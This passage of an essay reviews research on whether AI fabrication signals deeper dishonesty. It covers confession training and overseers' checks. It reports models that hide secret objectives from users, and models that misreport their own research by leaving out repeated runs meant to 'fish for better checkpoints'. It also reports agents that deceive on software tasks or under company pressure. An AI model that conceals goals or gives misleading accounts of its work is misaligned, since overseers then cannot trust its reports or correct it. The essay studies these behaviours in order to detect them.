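If all false statements came from one dishonest disposition, teaching a model to be honest about some of them should make it more honest about the rest. Manas Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI tested something close to this in 2025 by training models to confess. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes a method in which the model first answers, then writes a separate confession about what it did. The reward for an honest confession doesn't depend on how well the model did the task, so the model loses no reward by admitting to a shortcut. The confessions missed few cases of misbehaviour.

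But Yona and colleagues point out that this training didn't carry over to hallucinations, which is evidence against a single disposition. This result doesn't show that the models were sincere whenever they fabricated, since an indifferent model might also fail to register that it was guessing.

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) did find, in *Spilling the Beans*, that confession can carry over from factual errors to secret objectives. They trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on 770 short conversations about school-level facts. In half of them, the model gave a false answer and then admitted it was false when the user asked. The researchers then gave the model long tasks with a secret objective. For instance, it had to arrange a trip using only American Airlines flights, although they were far more expensive, and hide this objective from the user.

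Before it was trained to be honest about its conduct, the model always denied having a secret objective. Afterwards it almost always admitted to having one when it did, and almost never falsely claimed to have one. The F1 score, which is 1 for perfect detection and 0 if no true case is detected, rose from 0 to 0.98. The model also revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task. But it pursued the secret objectives as successfully as before.

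Another experiment shows why the difference between a lie and an honest error matters for such training. Li, Phuong and Tan chose questions so hard that GPT-4.1 got them wrong ten times out of ten, usually with the same wrong answer. When they trained the model to call that answer false and the correct one true, the carry-over to secret objectives mostly disappeared. Much of it returned when they instead trained the model to endorse the wrong answer, which it apparently believed, and to reject the correct one.

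The habit of reporting one's own beliefs was therefore the main thing that carried over. If an overseer made a model confess to the brain myth as though it had lied, the model might learn something about brains but little about honesty. The experiment is less informative about DeepSeek-V3's dates, because the model had no consistent answer to endorse or reject.

Disobedience may explain part of the effect. When a developer's instruction conflicted with a user's, the trained model followed the developer's 61% of the time, down from 72% before training. The order to keep the objective secret was an instruction of the same kind. Li, Phuong and Tan think this contributed to the confessions but probably wasn't the main cause. The secret objectives also came from the prompt, so a model might be less forthcoming about an aim it acquired in training.

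Confessions can also be unreliable in the other direction. In *Did you lie?* (2026), a Llama model with 70 billion parameters admitted to making up citations in 8 of 40 answers, although it hadn't been trained to make them up. Two Qwen models each did this once. Llama's admissions may have been true, since most models make up citations occasionally. But it confessed about as often to other traits it hadn't been trained to have, such as promoting itself, so it may have been too ready to agree with an accusation.

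### Whether falsehood spreads

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, trained small open models on wrong answers in maths and medicine and on insecure code, then used MASK to test their honesty in other settings. On items where the prompt supplies the relevant fact, a Llama model scored 34.3 for honesty after training on wrong maths and 56.9 after training on correct maths. For medicine the scores were 38.0 and 55.1. Ignorance is unlikely to explain these differences, since the prompt contained the fact.

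The results varied. Training on wrong maths had the opposite effect on MASK's disinformation items. When Hu and colleagues mixed a small proportion of bad medical answers into ordinary training data, the Llama model scored slightly better on a separate deception test than it did without them.

Li, Phuong and Tan saw a similar effect in GPT-4.1. When they trained it to give some false answers but not to admit them, its accuracy in reporting whether its answers were true fell from 99% to 72%. Guessing would give 50%.

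Both experiments suggest that training a model to say false things can make it less honest in other ways. But GPT-4.1 surely knew most of the school-level facts it learned to misstate, and the Llama model probably knew some of its material too. Learning to contradict what it knows is closer to learning to lie than to learning to guess. A better test of fabrication would reward a model for inventing answers only when it didn't know the real ones, and measure how often it lied about things it knew.

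Some evidence suggests that fabrication and other faults share a mechanism. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for neurons (individual units inside a model) whose activity predicts hallucination. Fewer than one in a thousand neurons were enough to predict it fairly well, and in most of the models this worked even for questions about things that don't exist, such as who manufactures an imaginary medicine. When the researchers amplified these neurons, the models generally became more willing to accept false premises, abandon correct answers that a user doubted, and follow harmful instructions. Gao and colleagues call this over-compliance, a tendency to satisfy the user at the expense of truth or safety.

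If they are right, a fabrication is reason to suspect that the model will also try to please the user in other ways. It would be weaker evidence that the model will lie to serve an aim of its own, since such a lie might well displease the user.

The finding looks weaker after a partial replication. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, confirmed that such neurons predict hallucination in two small models. But 19 of the 22 neurons they found in one model behaved much like neurons their method had not selected. Switching off nine of them lowered that model's accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%. The effect is small, and accuracy should have risen if the neurons cause errors, although the scoring counted refusals as wrong and the model may have refused more often. Cavus and colleagues didn't test whether the neurons also affect sycophancy or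 obedience to harmful requests.

Training could also be a common cause of fabrication and dishonesty. In the shopping experiment in *Machine Bullshit*, the same reward made both baseless claims and claims that contradicted the model's notes far more common. An overseer who noticed only the baseless claims would have had good reason to suspect that the model was also contradicting its notes. So when a model fabricates, an overseer has reason to examine its training, even if none of the fabrications is a lie.

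### Misleading reports of research

The overseer's worry is most concrete when models report on their own research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to invent a better method of training language models. Neither came close to a recent method devised by people, but their write-ups implied that they had succeeded.

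Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to score well by luck. Their transcripts show they recognised this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the trained model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Both also presented their methods as newer than they were.

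Owen and Bye say that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue", because the problem was mostly what they left out. A test that checks whether a model's statements contradict its beliefs could therefore miss it. The omissions also differ from inventing a birthday, since the models had the relevant information in front of them. The remark about fishing makes it unlikely that they left things out through ignorance. Still, Owen and Bye think it is unclear how far the models were cheating on purpose, confused or just incoherent.

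The test doesn't show that fabrication predicts misleading reports, because it didn't compare models that fabricate often with models that rarely do. Researchers could measure how often each of a few dozen models invents facts and how often it misreports its own experiments, then check whether the two rates are correlated after controlling for differences in ability.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

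The label also matters for choosing a remedy. Better knowledge suits a model that makes honest errors, and different rewards suit one that is indifferent to the truth. But a model that lies to achieve a goal needs closer scrutiny, including unexpected checks, because it may adapt to the checks it expects.

A model's response to a remedy can indicate the cause of its deception. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026) tested models on software work in which deception was tempting. When the models were instructed to be honest and allowed to refuse unreasonable requests, their rate of what the paper calls active deception fell from 63% to 18%. Models pursuing some aim of their own would have had less reason to stop, so much of this deception was probably an attempt to satisfy a request.

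Counting false statements isn't always enough to tell whether a remedy worked. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) studied models that served customers under pressure to favour the company. Training aimed at honesty made them lie less. Another kind of training made their lies succeed more often, without clearly changing how often they lied under pressure. In terms of the condition above, this second kind of training lowered the chance of catching an error, so an overseer who only counted lies would have missed the harm.

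An overseer also should not assume that a remedy for one kind of falsehood works on another. Hopkins and colleagues found that a lie detector trained on one false claim of inability also recognised deliberately bad chess, while detectors trained on factual lies failed on lies told in a role. They think the detectors had learned the features of each situation rather than those common to deceit. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that debate can discourage models from exploiting flaws in an AI judge's scoring, but leaves the effect of debate on deception and sycophancy to future work.

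### Mistakes in both directions

An overseer who treated every fabrication as deceit would usually be wrong. With the illustrative numbers, there is about a 9% chance that a model that has fabricated once lies to achieve an aim. The mistake would waste investigators' time and could do damage if it shaped training. Heavy penalties can teach a model to claim ignorance of things it knows, and forcing it to disown its sincere beliefs seems to remove much of the benefit of teaching it to confess.

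A fabrication makes it less likely that a model is sincere, and it may point to a reward that also encourages worse falsehoods. An overseer who dismissed every fabrication as a glitch would ignore this evidence. "Glitch" is an especially poor description when the model had the facts available, as with Claude's "verified end-to-end" and the research write-ups, which were both about work the models had just done.

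Often the overseer doesn't have to choose, because a follow-up test takes little effort. If a model that has fabricated then keeps to its stated belief under pressure, the probability that it lies for an aim falls from 9% to its starting value of about 5%. If it contradicts the belief, the probability rises to 41%. For a report like Claude's, an even simpler precaution is to compare it with the session record before anyone relies on it.
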